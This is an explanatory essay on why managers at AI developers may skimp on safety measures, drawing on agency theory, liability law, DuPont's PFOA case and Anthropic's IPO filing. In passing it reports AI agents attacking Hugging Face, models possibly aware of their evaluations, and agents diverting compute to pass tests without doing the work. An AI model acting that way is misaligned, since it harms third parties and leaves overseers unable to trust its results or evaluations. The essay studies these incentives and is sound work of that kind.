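# Managers' incentives to adopt or skimp on AI safety measures

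## The managers, the firm and the safety measures they decide on

Managers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much of the company's money, staff and computing power to use to make its systems less likely to cause harm. A manager's interests can differ from those of the company's owners, and the owners' interests can differ from the public's, so a company may do too little about safety even when nobody in it wants an accident. Economists and lawyers have studied such conflicts for about fifty years, mostly in older industries. Their work also applies to AI companies, where outsiders find it especially hard to see how well a company has tested its product.

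In a typical case, a developer has announced that its new model will come out on the first of the month. Ten days before that date, the team that checks the model for dangerous abilities asks for three more weeks of testing because an early result suggests that the model may be able to break into computer systems unaided. Customers are waiting, and a rival is preparing its own release. Without knowing what the tests would find, someone has to decide whether to delay the release for them.

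Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, routinely make such choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said in the filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could develop so quickly that it would lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them.

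### The people who decide and the people they decide for

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of delegated decisions. One party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something on the principal's behalf and hands over some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. In a company the principals are the owners and the agents are the managers, though at some AI developers a separate body holds the company's mission, or the founders keep control after selling most of the shares. (The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a single founders' share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters.)

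*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the term "principal-agent problem" to AI systems that act on a user's behalf, but the agents discussed here are people.

Several kinds of manager influence the three-week test. The chief executive can move the release date. Founders are hard to contradict because they often hold both an executive post and a large block of votes. The head of research decides what to train and when, and the head of product has promised the date to customers. The leads who divide computing power among teams also have influence, though they are easy to overlook. If the test needs chips that a training run is using, the person who assigns the chips may settle the question before the chief executive hears of it.

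Jensen and Meckling observed that agency problems arise at every level of management. Division heads are the chief executive's agents, and a chief executive who cannot fully control them loses from their choices much as the owners lose from the chief executive's. So division heads may skip a safety test that the chief executive sincerely wants.

They also warned against thinking of a company as a person with motives, since it is a legal fiction that ties together contracts among individuals. An investigation of a safety failure that concludes "the company chose to ship" leaves out who chose and what that person stood to gain. Armour, Gordon and Min, in *Short-Changing Compliance*, make a similar complaint about compliance programmes, the systems companies use to keep their employees within the law. Prosecutors encourage these programmes by offering firms lower penalties, but managers decide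 how much a firm invests in them.

### What delegation costs the owners

Jensen and Meckling divide agency cost into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, through budgets, pay and operating rules as well as inspection. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would suit the principal best. If a manager skips a test that was worth running, the resulting lawsuits and lost customers are part of the residual loss. Owners would be unwise to aim for a residual loss of zero, because every further check also costs money.

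Part-ownership does not remove the conflict. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a manager who holds 95 per cent of the shares bears only 95 cents of each company dollar spent on personal comforts, and the other shareholders bear the other five. The manager therefore keeps spending until the last dollar brings no more satisfaction than 95 cents in hand.

The same reasoning applies to the test. Let F be the amount by which skipping it lowers the value of the company, after counting the sales gained by releasing earlier. Let b be what the manager gains personally from skipping it: a bonus for meeting the date, prestige, or an easier month. A sole owner skips the test only if b is greater than F, but a manager who owns a fraction α of the company skips it once b is greater than αF. For a manager with a one per cent stake, a personal gain of $1 million outweighs any loss to the company below $100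 million. The incentive to skip the test comes from b, all of which goes to the manager. The shares do not add to it, provided the manager holds them until the harm shows, because they carry the same fraction of the cost of delay as of the cost of harm.

Jensen and Meckling used personal comforts as a convenient illustration, but they thought the most important conflict was probably over effort. In their account, as managers' stake in the firm falls, they become less willing to take on projects that are troublesome to manage or that require learning about new technology. Much safety work is of this kind.

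A founder who sells shares may bear all of these costs. Suppose the company would be worth V* under a sole owner, but only V′ once the founder holds a fraction α and changes behavior as a result. Buyers who foresee the change pay (1 − α)V′ for their shares, so the founder's wealth is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′. The founder bears the whole loss, V* − V′, and therefore has a reason to accept monitoring or hire an independent auditor before anyone demands it.

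That result depends on buyers judging the founder's behaviour correctly on average, and they have little information for judging it on AI safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The model also treats everything as one decision at one moment, so it leaves out the central point of *Taking Compliance Seriously*, that managers with stock-based pay look ahead only to the day they expect to sell their shares.

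### Why the owners cannot simply check

If owners could see what managers do, they could order the test and dismiss anyone who skipped it. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the name "hidden action" to cases where they cannot see this. In these cases, the principal (here, the owners) does not directly observe the action of the agent (the managers), and the outcome depends partly on that action and partly on chance. Without chance, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

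Both conditions hold for the three-week test. If the head of product drops it and nothing goes wrong, the owners see an on-time launch and a quarter without incidents, which is probably what they would have seen after a careful test that found nothing. If something does go wrong, they still can't conclude much, because careful testing also misses problems. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training which may go unnoticed until after release. The rarer the harm, the more releases owners would need to observe before they could judge a manager's care from the results. They can't rely on this approach when the harm could destroy the company.

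Arrow distinguishes hidden action from hidden information, where the agent has seen something that the principal has not. The principal may then observe the decision but be unable to judge it. For example, a board may know that the model was released on the first of the month but not know about an odd early result. With AI, the managers themselves may also lack the information. Anthropic told investors that models may be aware of its evaluations, which limits how far it can assess their safety. A manager who says "we did not know" may therefore be telling the truth, and an outsider will struggle to distinguish honest ignorance from a decision not to look.

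Arrow thought that people were motivated by more than money. Doctors come close to the textbook agent, because patients cannot check their diligence, yet doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that, in the theory, comes from pay. Researchers and engineers at AI companies may have such standards too, so managers whose actions are hidden could skimp unnoticed but will not necessarily do so.

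### What safety measures cost, and who can see them

A safety measure is anything a firm does to make its AI less likely to cause harm. Different measures use different resources, and outsiders can see some measures far better than others.

| Safety measure | Main costs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Computing power, specialist staff, delay | The published results, though not the tests that the team dropped |
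| Filters and monitoring on the live product | Computing power for each request, a weaker product when harmless requests fail | Refusals, but rarely the misuse that slips through |
| Containment: limits on what a model can reach during training and testing | Engineers' time, slower research | Almost nothing until a model gets out |
| Security against theft of the model | Money, staff, less convenient work for everyone | Almost nothing until a breach |
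| Alignment research: work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend | Research staff, computing power | Papers, if the company publishes them |
| Postponing a release or a training run | Revenue, ground lost to rivals | A missed date, if the company had announced one |

Figures for these costs are scarce. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in its prospectus and said that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The company had earlier given one figure: during one week that it sampled in July 2026, safety work took up about 6 per cent of its research computing power. This is the company's own count for a single week, and it leaves out staff and delay. Investors also cannot convert it into dollars. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)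 puts the company's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, but Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers, and the 6 per cent refers to research alone.

Delay may well be the burden of safety measures that managers feel most. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. The timing shows how little time the release schedule leaves for a request like the one for three more weeks, though it doesn't show that anyone cut a test short.

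A safety measure that outsiders can see may win over customers and regulators as well as reduce harm, whereas containment or security benefits the firm only by preventing accidents. A manager short of resources therefore has a reason to favour visible measures. Outsiders can also underestimate how much a firm is willing to do for safety. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, as a company trying to attract investors might well do.

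### Adopting, delaying and underfunding

A firm adopts a safety measure when it commits to the measure and provides what the measure needs early enough to make a difference. Anthropic appears to have done this when it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, a delay The Indian Express reports from the filing.

Delaying a measure means carrying it out later than when it would have done the most good. In the opening example, the developer would release the model on the first of the month and run the test afterwards. (Delaying a *release*, by contrast, is itself a safety measure.) If the late test finds a problem, fixing it can be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify released models "at significant expense".

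Underfunding is harder to catch. The team gets a tenth of the chips it asked for and one week instead of three, so it runs a less thorough test and finds nothing. The company can then truthfully say that it tested the model for this danger before release.

Rejecting, delaying or underfunding a safety measure is not wrong in itself, since some tests duplicate others and some would cost far more than they could save. It counts as skimping here only if the measure would have raised firm value, which is the present value of all future profits to the owners. The three-week test would raise firm value if the losses it would probably prevent are larger than the profit lost to the delay.

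Firms that only use AI built by others face the same decisions on a smaller scale. They choose whether to check a system's output, what data employees may enter and whether to write a policy. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) studied a consulting firm in which junior analysts could gain by using ChatGPT quietly, while the firm carried the risk of false statements and leaked client secrets. Mid-level managers, randomly assigned to two rooms, assessed pitch documents written with and without ChatGPT. Only the managers in one room learned how the analysts had produced each document. Disclosure narrowed the information gap but did not significantly lower agency costs overall, because managers undervalued the work of analysts who had used the tool. The experiment involved one firm, two analysts and a model that is now very old.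 Even so, it suggests that giving managers more information will not help much if they then reward the wrong behaviour.

### Two gaps, and why closing one may leave the other open

The gap discussed so far, between a manager's interests and the firm's, harms the owners. A manager who skips a test that would have raised firm value costs the owners money, and better pay, better reporting or a stronger board may prevent this.

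The firm's interests differ from society's over harm that the firm does not pay for, which economists call an externality. Arrow treats this as a principal-agent problem too, with society as the principal and a polluter, whose actions nobody can fully monitor, as the agent. An AI developer whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers may lose some customers and settle a lawsuit, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage.

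*Directors' Rewards*, by Armour, Gordon and Min, opens with the conventional view that managers who maximise shareholder value within the law also serve society. Anthropic offers investors a hopeful version of this view when it says of safe and reliable AI that "the market will reward it", although it also describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The conventional view holds to the extent that markets and courts make a firm pay for the harm it does, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs* points out that authorities hesitate to impose fines large enough to deter misconduct, for fear of hurting a company's employees and customers. If the authorities fine managers instead, shareholders who want the misconduct can try to offset the fines by raising stock-based pay until managers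 gain from it again, though this can be very expensive for the shareholders.

Some of the harm falls on competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careless developer therefore puts its rivals' profits at risk along with its own, however much those rivals test their models.

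Suppose a three-week delay for the test would cost the developer more than the test could save it, but less than the test could save the developer and everyone else combined. A manager perfectly loyal to the firm skips the test. Directors have no skimping to uncover, and tying the manager's pay more closely to firm value will not change the decision.

It could even make matters worse. Jensen and Meckling count charitable giving among the private benefits that a manager may take at the owners' expense. By the same logic, a chief executive who holds back a model out of concern for the public, at a net cost to the shareholders, imposes an agency cost on them. A pay scheme that removed that cost would bring the release forward. In such a case, the test will be run only if someone changes what the firm pays for harm, through liability or regulation, or gives control to people who want something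 besides profit.

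## Working out how much safety is worth to the firm

A company can work out whether a safety measure would raise firm value the same way it would for any other investment, by comparing the measure's cost with the losses it would probably prevent.

Let C be the cost of the measure today, including any profit lost to delay. Let Δp be the amount by which the measure lowers the chance of an incident in a given year, and L the loss to the firm if an incident happens. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that the owners could earn elsewhere at similar risk, and T is the number of years for which the measure works. The firm should adopt the measure if

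C < Σ Δp × L / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to T.

The rule assumes that owners care only about the average result, not the spread around it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) makes the same assumption in its study of the chemical company DuPont, because investors who hold shares in many companies usually decide by expected value.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer can install a stronger system for testing its models and limiting what they can access. The system costs $100 million now, including the cost of delaying the next release. It cuts the chance of a serious incident from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent a year for five years, after which it is obsolete. An incident does $12 billion of harm, of which the developer bears $2 billion and other companies and the public bear the rest. The discount rate is 10 per cent.

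On average, the system saves the firm 2 per cent of $2 billion, or $40 million, each year. Discounted to today, five years of these savings are worth about $152 million. After the $100 million cost, the firm gains about $52 million. This is F, the amount that skipping the measure costs the owners.

For society the yearly saving is 2 per cent of $12 billion, or $240 million. Five years of that saving is worth about $910 million today, so the net gain is about $810 million.

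The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Net value to the firm | Net value to society | Where the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +$52m | +$810m | |
| The measure costs $200m | −$48m | +$710m | A cost of $152m |
| The yearly chance falls only to 2% | −$24m | +$355m | A fall of 1.3 percentage points |
| The firm bears only $1bn of the harm | −$24m | +$810m | A loss of $1.3bn |
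| The measure works for two years | −$31m | +$317m | Just over three years |
| The discount rate is 20% | +$20m | +$618m | A rate of 29% |
| The firm pays ten years after each incident | −$42m | +$810m | A lag of 4.4 years |

Society gains in every row, but the firm loses in five of them. Modest changes to the inputs can reverse whether the measure is worthwhile for the firm, and nobody can observe the most important inputs. A manager who wants to release on time need only argue that the system would cut the risk to 2 per cent instead of 1. Few people could prove otherwise, and an honest manager might make the same argument. The measure's lifetime is especially important in AI because developers replace their models so quickly that a safeguard built for one model may not last the three years it needs to pay for itself.

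### What brings losses home to an AI company

The firm's $2 billion loss could come from courts, regulators, customers, staff or interrupted work. The clearest recent figures come from courts and regulators, though they concern social media rather than AI.

On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, settled claims that it had designed the two apps to be addictive to children and had concealed the risks. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) gives the sum as $17.1 billion and calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. By Meta's own breakdown, reported in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026), about $12.7 billion goes to the states and another $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok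 and YouTube. Meta's total is higher because it includes a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas, according to the National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it.

Meta will pay the $12.7 billion over ten years. If the ten instalments are equal, they are worth about $7.8 billion today at the example's 10 per cent discount rate. The settlement also changes the products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. Because Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps, the limits may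 add substantially to the cost.

The Meta case shows how a large claim can arise, though Meta denies wrongdoing and the case doesn't establish how a court would treat harm done by an AI model. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* explains that American law has for decades protected platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states sued over Meta's own designs, business practices and statements. An AI developer also designs its product and makes public statements about its safety. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and Meta's share price fell. DT Next also reports that New Mexico won judgments of more than $900 million against Meta, which is challenging them. A Los Angeles case about harm to one teenager cost Meta only $4.2 million in damages, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

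A firm is less certain to bear the cost of harm it causes other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack as a case where a firm's AI agents impose costs on other firms. Hugging Face's losses become a loss to OpenAI only if Hugging Face recovers the money or OpenAI's own customers, staff or regulators react.

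Customers may leave a developer whose model has leaked their files, and researchers may not want to work for one they consider careless. Shapira and Zingales are sceptical of the popular view that companies which do good find it easier to keep customers, attract talent and raise money. They argue that the threat of a damaged reputation deters companies from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, spread over many people and probabilistic. A developer would therefore lose customers quickly if its AI agent deleted a bank's records, but might not lose any if its model made fraud slightly easier everywhere.

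An incident can also stop work inside the company. The Indian Express put Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for half a year, or about $340 million a week. If a quarter of that paid for training (an invented share), a two-week halt would leave about $170 million of computing power idle. That is more than the cost of the measure in the example, although the company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. The halt would also delay the next model. Managers can predict these costs more easily than a jury's verdict, and the costs arrive within weeks.

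### When customers want safety, how much of that reaches the developer

Many developers sell their models to businesses, which build products on them and deal with the public themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies how much safety such a market produces, using a mathematical model in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but may damage an agency's reputation by, for instance, giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

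The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures by the amount of safety training data.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

In the main version, accidents cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model is a, b is how expensive imperfect training is, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because data the provider collects for everyone suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own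 data.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last move. A firm with lower costs sells more in step 4, so in step 3 each firm adds training until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This gives every firm a target level of safety, k_m. If the provider has supplied n^ρ, the firm adds only the difference, k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has reached the target.

In step 2 a safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it and has a reason to invest even though accidents do not hurt it. But the firms bargain too, and keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and captures half the gain, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the joint profit of everyone in the market, so long as the firms still add some training of their own. The firms would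 collectively be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates alone and none of them arranges it.

When agencies compete, one with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The agency values those sales, but for the industry as a whole they only move from one firm to another, so each firm generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But stronger competition doesn't always increase total safety, because it also reduces the profits that safety investment protects.

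Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. His model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become less frequent as training data grows, and it assumes that the firms using the AI pay for accidents. It includes only one AI provider, so it cannot show what happens when developers race each other. For everyday failures, a board can use it as a reason to check whether the developer's contracts let it charge more for a safer AI model. If they do not, the developer has less reason to pay for safety that its customers want.

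### Why firm value itself can call for too little safety

In the example, $10 billion of the harm from each incident is an externality. If the measure cost $500 million, its net value would be about −$348 million to the firm and +$410 million to society. At any cost between $152 million and $910 million, the measure is worth adopting for society but not for the firm.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would remove this gap, but only while the firm can afford to pay. Under limited liability, owners lose no more than they invested. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with assets of $30,000 treats an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000. Shavell applies the same reasoning to an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could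 cause losses in the billions. The company may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion could cause a rarer and larger incident, which would do $1 trillion of harm, and that courts would hold it liable for all of the harm. The same $100 million system cuts the yearly chance of the incident from 0.03 per cent to 0.01 per cent for five years. Society's expected saving is worth about $758 million. The owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected saving is worth only $76 million, and the system lowers firm value by $24 million. Raising the developer's liability to $2 trillion would not change this, because the owners could still lose only $100 billion.

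Those figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. Suppose courts regard the $100 million system as proper care. By installing it, the developer escapes the whole 0.03 per cent yearly chance of losing $100 billion. That is worth about $114 million, so the system is now worth installing. But a court must know what proper care requires, and developers are still working out how to test their own models.

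Insurance is a limited remedy. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover against a $100,000 loss would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else, so the person may sensibly decline to buy it. If the person does buy it, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can tie the premium to equipment it can inspect, but Shavell doubted that it could easily tell how well a utility trains its plant operators. Similarly, an AI developer's insurer could confirm that a monitoring system exists, but would find it harder to learn whether anyone investigates the alerts.

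Pommey (2026) shows that it matters how a regulator divides penalties among those responsible when an owner hires someone to take precautions on the owner's behalf and the people responsible may be unable to pay. In the standard theory, the division makes no difference because those responsible can compensate one another.

Racing lowers the private value of safety further. Suppose two identical developers are considering the original $100 million measure. If both install it, each gains $52 million. If only one does, it releases later and loses $80 million of profit to its rival, which leaves it $28 million worse off and the rival $80 million better off. Each developer does better by skipping the measure whatever the other does, so both skip it and gain nothing instead of $52 million each. This happens only if a developer that installs the measure alone would lose more than $52 million to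 its rival. If it would lose less, each developer should install the measure whatever the other does.

Meta's settlement includes an unusual provision to address this problem. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the default limit for minors falls from two hours to one and Meta pays more. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the conditional increase in payment as an apparent attempt to limit the competitive harm to Meta if the others refuse. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework's success depended on all other social media platforms following.

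Competition can also encourage safety, as it does among Tsoy's travel agencies. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has an advantage over its rivals. A developer gets no such advantage from containment, because customers cannot see it.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a company's own calculation, because the necessary documents normally stay private. Litigation against DuPont made thousands of them public, and Shapira and Zingales used them to work out what the company stood to gain from polluting.

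DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its staff knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood. That year they found it in the drinking water of communities near a plant in West Virginia. Executives met to choose between giving up PFOA, continuing to use it but reducing emissions, and continuing as before. They continued as before, and the company later doubled production.

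An incinerator to reduce the emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value these costs at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate that the pollution cost at least $369 million, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for society. The $369 million covers only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby and leaves out environmental damage.

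The calculation was different for shareholders. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements and related costs, most of it decades later. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments to 1984 at 9.8 per cent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, which gives a total of about $100 million. At that rate, the largest payment, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984. Spending $19 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 19 per cent.

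Shapira and Zingales think executives probably put the chance lower. DuPont paid as much as it did because of several unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the other side. Company emails turned up that their writers had not expected anyone to find. West Virginia's highest court had just adopted an unusual doctrine that allowed people to claim before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then used settlement money to fund a health study of 65,000 people. If each of these four events had an independent 50 per cent chance, all four would happen only about 6 per cent of the time.

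This part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic. Shapira and Zingales estimate the odds that plaintiffs would succeed by the route they actually took, but plaintiffs might have succeeded by another. The 19 per cent figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation and depends on the high interest rates of 1984. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they cannot confirm what probability the executives had in mind, and that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. They conclude that pollution "may very well have been" the choice that maximised shareholder value. In hindsight, the incinerator would have saved the shareholders about $80 million in 1984 money.

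Delay did more than any other input to make pollution profitable, and the delay an AI developer faces will vary with the type of harm. A break-in by an AI agent may be discovered within days. Damage to users' mental health can take years to prove. The states began investigating Meta over such harm in 2021, sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. In the invented example, a lag of less than five years between the incident and the payment turns the measure from a gain for the firm into a loss.

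DuPont also had a reason not to learn more. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives ultimately refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties may strengthen this incentive to suppress information. An AI developer could reason the same way about testing a model before release. If the test finds a dangerous ability and the company releases the model anyway, the result may become evidence against the company. The adoption rule leaves out this cost of testing, which belongs in C if managers calculate purely for the owners, although it isn't a cost to society.

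### Whether owners would hold back because a catastrophe would hit them too

Pollution in West Virginia did not threaten most of DuPont's shareholders. Some people argue that a catastrophe caused by AI would be different, because the company's owners and managers would suffer along with everyone else. Limited liability protects their other assets from creditors, but not their lives. On this view, developers who understood the danger would have no reason to race towards it.

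The argument has some force, but much depends on how large a share of the company each owner holds. Suppose that a $100 million measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 100,000. Economists value such a reduction by what people would pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Shapira and Zingales note that the US Environmental Protection Agency used $9.1 million per life in 2009. If we round that up to $10 million, the measure is worth $100 to each person. An investor who owns one per cent of the company would pay $1 million of the cost. Even a founder who valued their own life at $1 billion would gain only $10,000 from the measure, so with a one per cent stake they would reject it on purely selfish grounds.

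An investor who owns less than a millionth of the company would pay less than $100 for the measure, so they should want it. The argument therefore works for small shareholders but fails for large ones, who have much more influence over the decision. At $100 per person, the measure would be worth $800 billion across eight billion people. The argument gets stronger as the danger grows. If the measure instead cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the founder who valued their life at $1 billion would gain $10 million from it and would be willing to pay the $1 million.

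Each company may also think that its own restraint would make little difference. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners did not intend, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors know the loss would hit them and take it into account when they value AI capacity. But each firm is too small to affect the total diverted, so it treats the chance of a loss as fixed. Together, the firms may then build more AI capacity than is good for them.

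In Pinter's example with two sectors, the market invests too little in one of them, so markets do not always overinvest. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking agents can help, but it does not necessarily help if all firms spend more on checking and keep capacity the same. Pinter assumes that each firm is tiny, which fits frontier developers poorly. There are few of them, and one that trains the world's most capable model may noticeably change the chance of a catastrophe. Such a developer has more reason to hold back than a firm in Pinter's model, though it still bears only its own part of the loss.

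Some underinvestment in safety comes from ignorance rather than a conflict of interests. Developers cannot easily predict the effects of putting a new kind of system into wide use, and a developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it would bear all the harm itself. Making it pay for accidents does little good if it doesn't expect any. Testing and research can correct the mistake, but a developer that pays for them and publishes the results also informs its competitors, so here too the firm gains less than society does.

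## Finding where a manager gains by skimping

A manager can agree that a safety measure would raise firm value and still do better personally by rejecting it. In the invented example, a $100 million system saves the developer an expected $152 million over five years. Suppose the chief executive plans to sell all their shares after two years. By then the system is expected to have saved about $69 million in today's money. The other $82 million is expected in years three to five, when somebody else owns the shares. If the buyers see the system's cost but not its future savings, the chief executive weighs $69 million in savings against the $100 million cost and rejects the system.

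The size of the chief executive's stake does not change the decision. A chief executive with one per cent of the shares gains about $306,000 by refusing, while the owners as a group lose $52 million.

### Selling before the savings arrive

Armour and colleagues made this argument about compliance programmes, which also cost money now and save it later. The authorities often take years to discover and punish misconduct. In their example, a firm has a 5 per cent chance of being investigated each year. The chief executive sells their shares after six years, roughly how long the average chief executive can expect to keep the job, and the chance of an investigation before then is about 26 per cent. Over twenty years it is nearly two-thirds, and most of that risk falls on the shareholders who stay. The problem is worse if the misconduct grows over time or employees cover it up, because the yearly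 risk is then highest after the chief executive has gone.

A manager who has sold could still fear prosecution, but probably not much. Armour and colleagues cite figures for agreements American prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2012 instead of taking them to trial. In two-thirds of these cases, prosecutors charged no individual. When they did charge someone, it was usually a subordinate rather than an officer.

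The table shows how the holding period changes the decision about the $100 million system. The last column gives the minimum fraction of the later savings that buyers would have to count when pricing the shares for the chief executive to accept the system.

| Sale after | Savings before the sale | Savings after the sale | Share of later savings that buyers must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $36m | $115m | 55% |
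| 2 years | $69m | $82m | 37% |
| 3 years | $99m | $52m | 1% |
| 4 years | $127m | $25m | None |

A manager who holds for a little over three years accepts the system even if buyers ignore all later savings. The longer incidents take to come to light, the longer a manager must hold to gain from the system. With a one-year delay, a manager who sold after two years would count only $33 million of savings.

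The holding period therefore matters most for measures that protect a firm for years, such as security or alignment research. It explains less about why a manager would skip the three-week test in the opening case, because a model that can break into computer systems may do so within weeks of its release, while nearly every manager still owns shares. A manager who skips that test probably has another reason, such as a bonus for meeting the release date.

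Armour and colleagues add that a calculation like the one behind the $152 million may understate what the owners gain. Companies generally cannot insure against penalties for misconduct, and nobody knows when one will come. A firm that lacks the cash has to sell assets or borrow on poor terms, perhaps just when it needs money for research. For an AI developer, a sudden $2 billion loss might mean cancelling a training run.

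### Why the share price may not correct this

If buyers understood what the system would save, they would pay more for the shares and the chief executive would gain by installing it. A partial understanding would be enough, since they would need to count only $31 million of the later $82 million. Armour and colleagues accept that investors see through short-sighted decisions in many areas of business. They think compliance is different because firms disclose almost nothing about it, and because managers who own shares prefer not to disclose more.

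In their numerical example, one firm in ten is high-risk because it pays aggressive bonuses and barely checks the people it hires, and the rest are low-risk. Managers know which kind of firm they run, but investors do not. A firm that the authorities penalise expects to pay $10 million, or $5 million if it has an effective compliance programme.

| | High-risk firm | Low-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty | 50% | 10% |
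| Cost of an effective programme | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected saving from the programme | $2.5m | $500,000 |
| Total expected cost with the programme | $3.1m | $700,000 |

High-risk and low-risk firms should both buy an effective programme. But if a high-risk firm spends $600,000 on one, investors can tell that it is high-risk, and they mark down its shares for the penalties it can still expect. If it spends $200,000 instead, it looks like a low-risk firm, although the money buys only a box-ticking programme, for which the authorities won't reduce its penalties.

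Investors foresee that some firms will do this but cannot tell which, so they deduct an average of $1.15 million from the value of every firm. The high-risk firm's market value is therefore $1.95 million higher than if its managers had bought the effective programme, and they sell before the authorities act. The firm's total expected cost rises from $3.1 million to $5.2 million, so its owners lose $2.1 million.

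A developer that announces an unusually expensive containment system may similarly lead investors to conclude that its models are dangerous enough to need one. Anthropic has chosen not to disclose its spending on safety research, which fits this explanation, though a company may also want to keep such figures from competitors.

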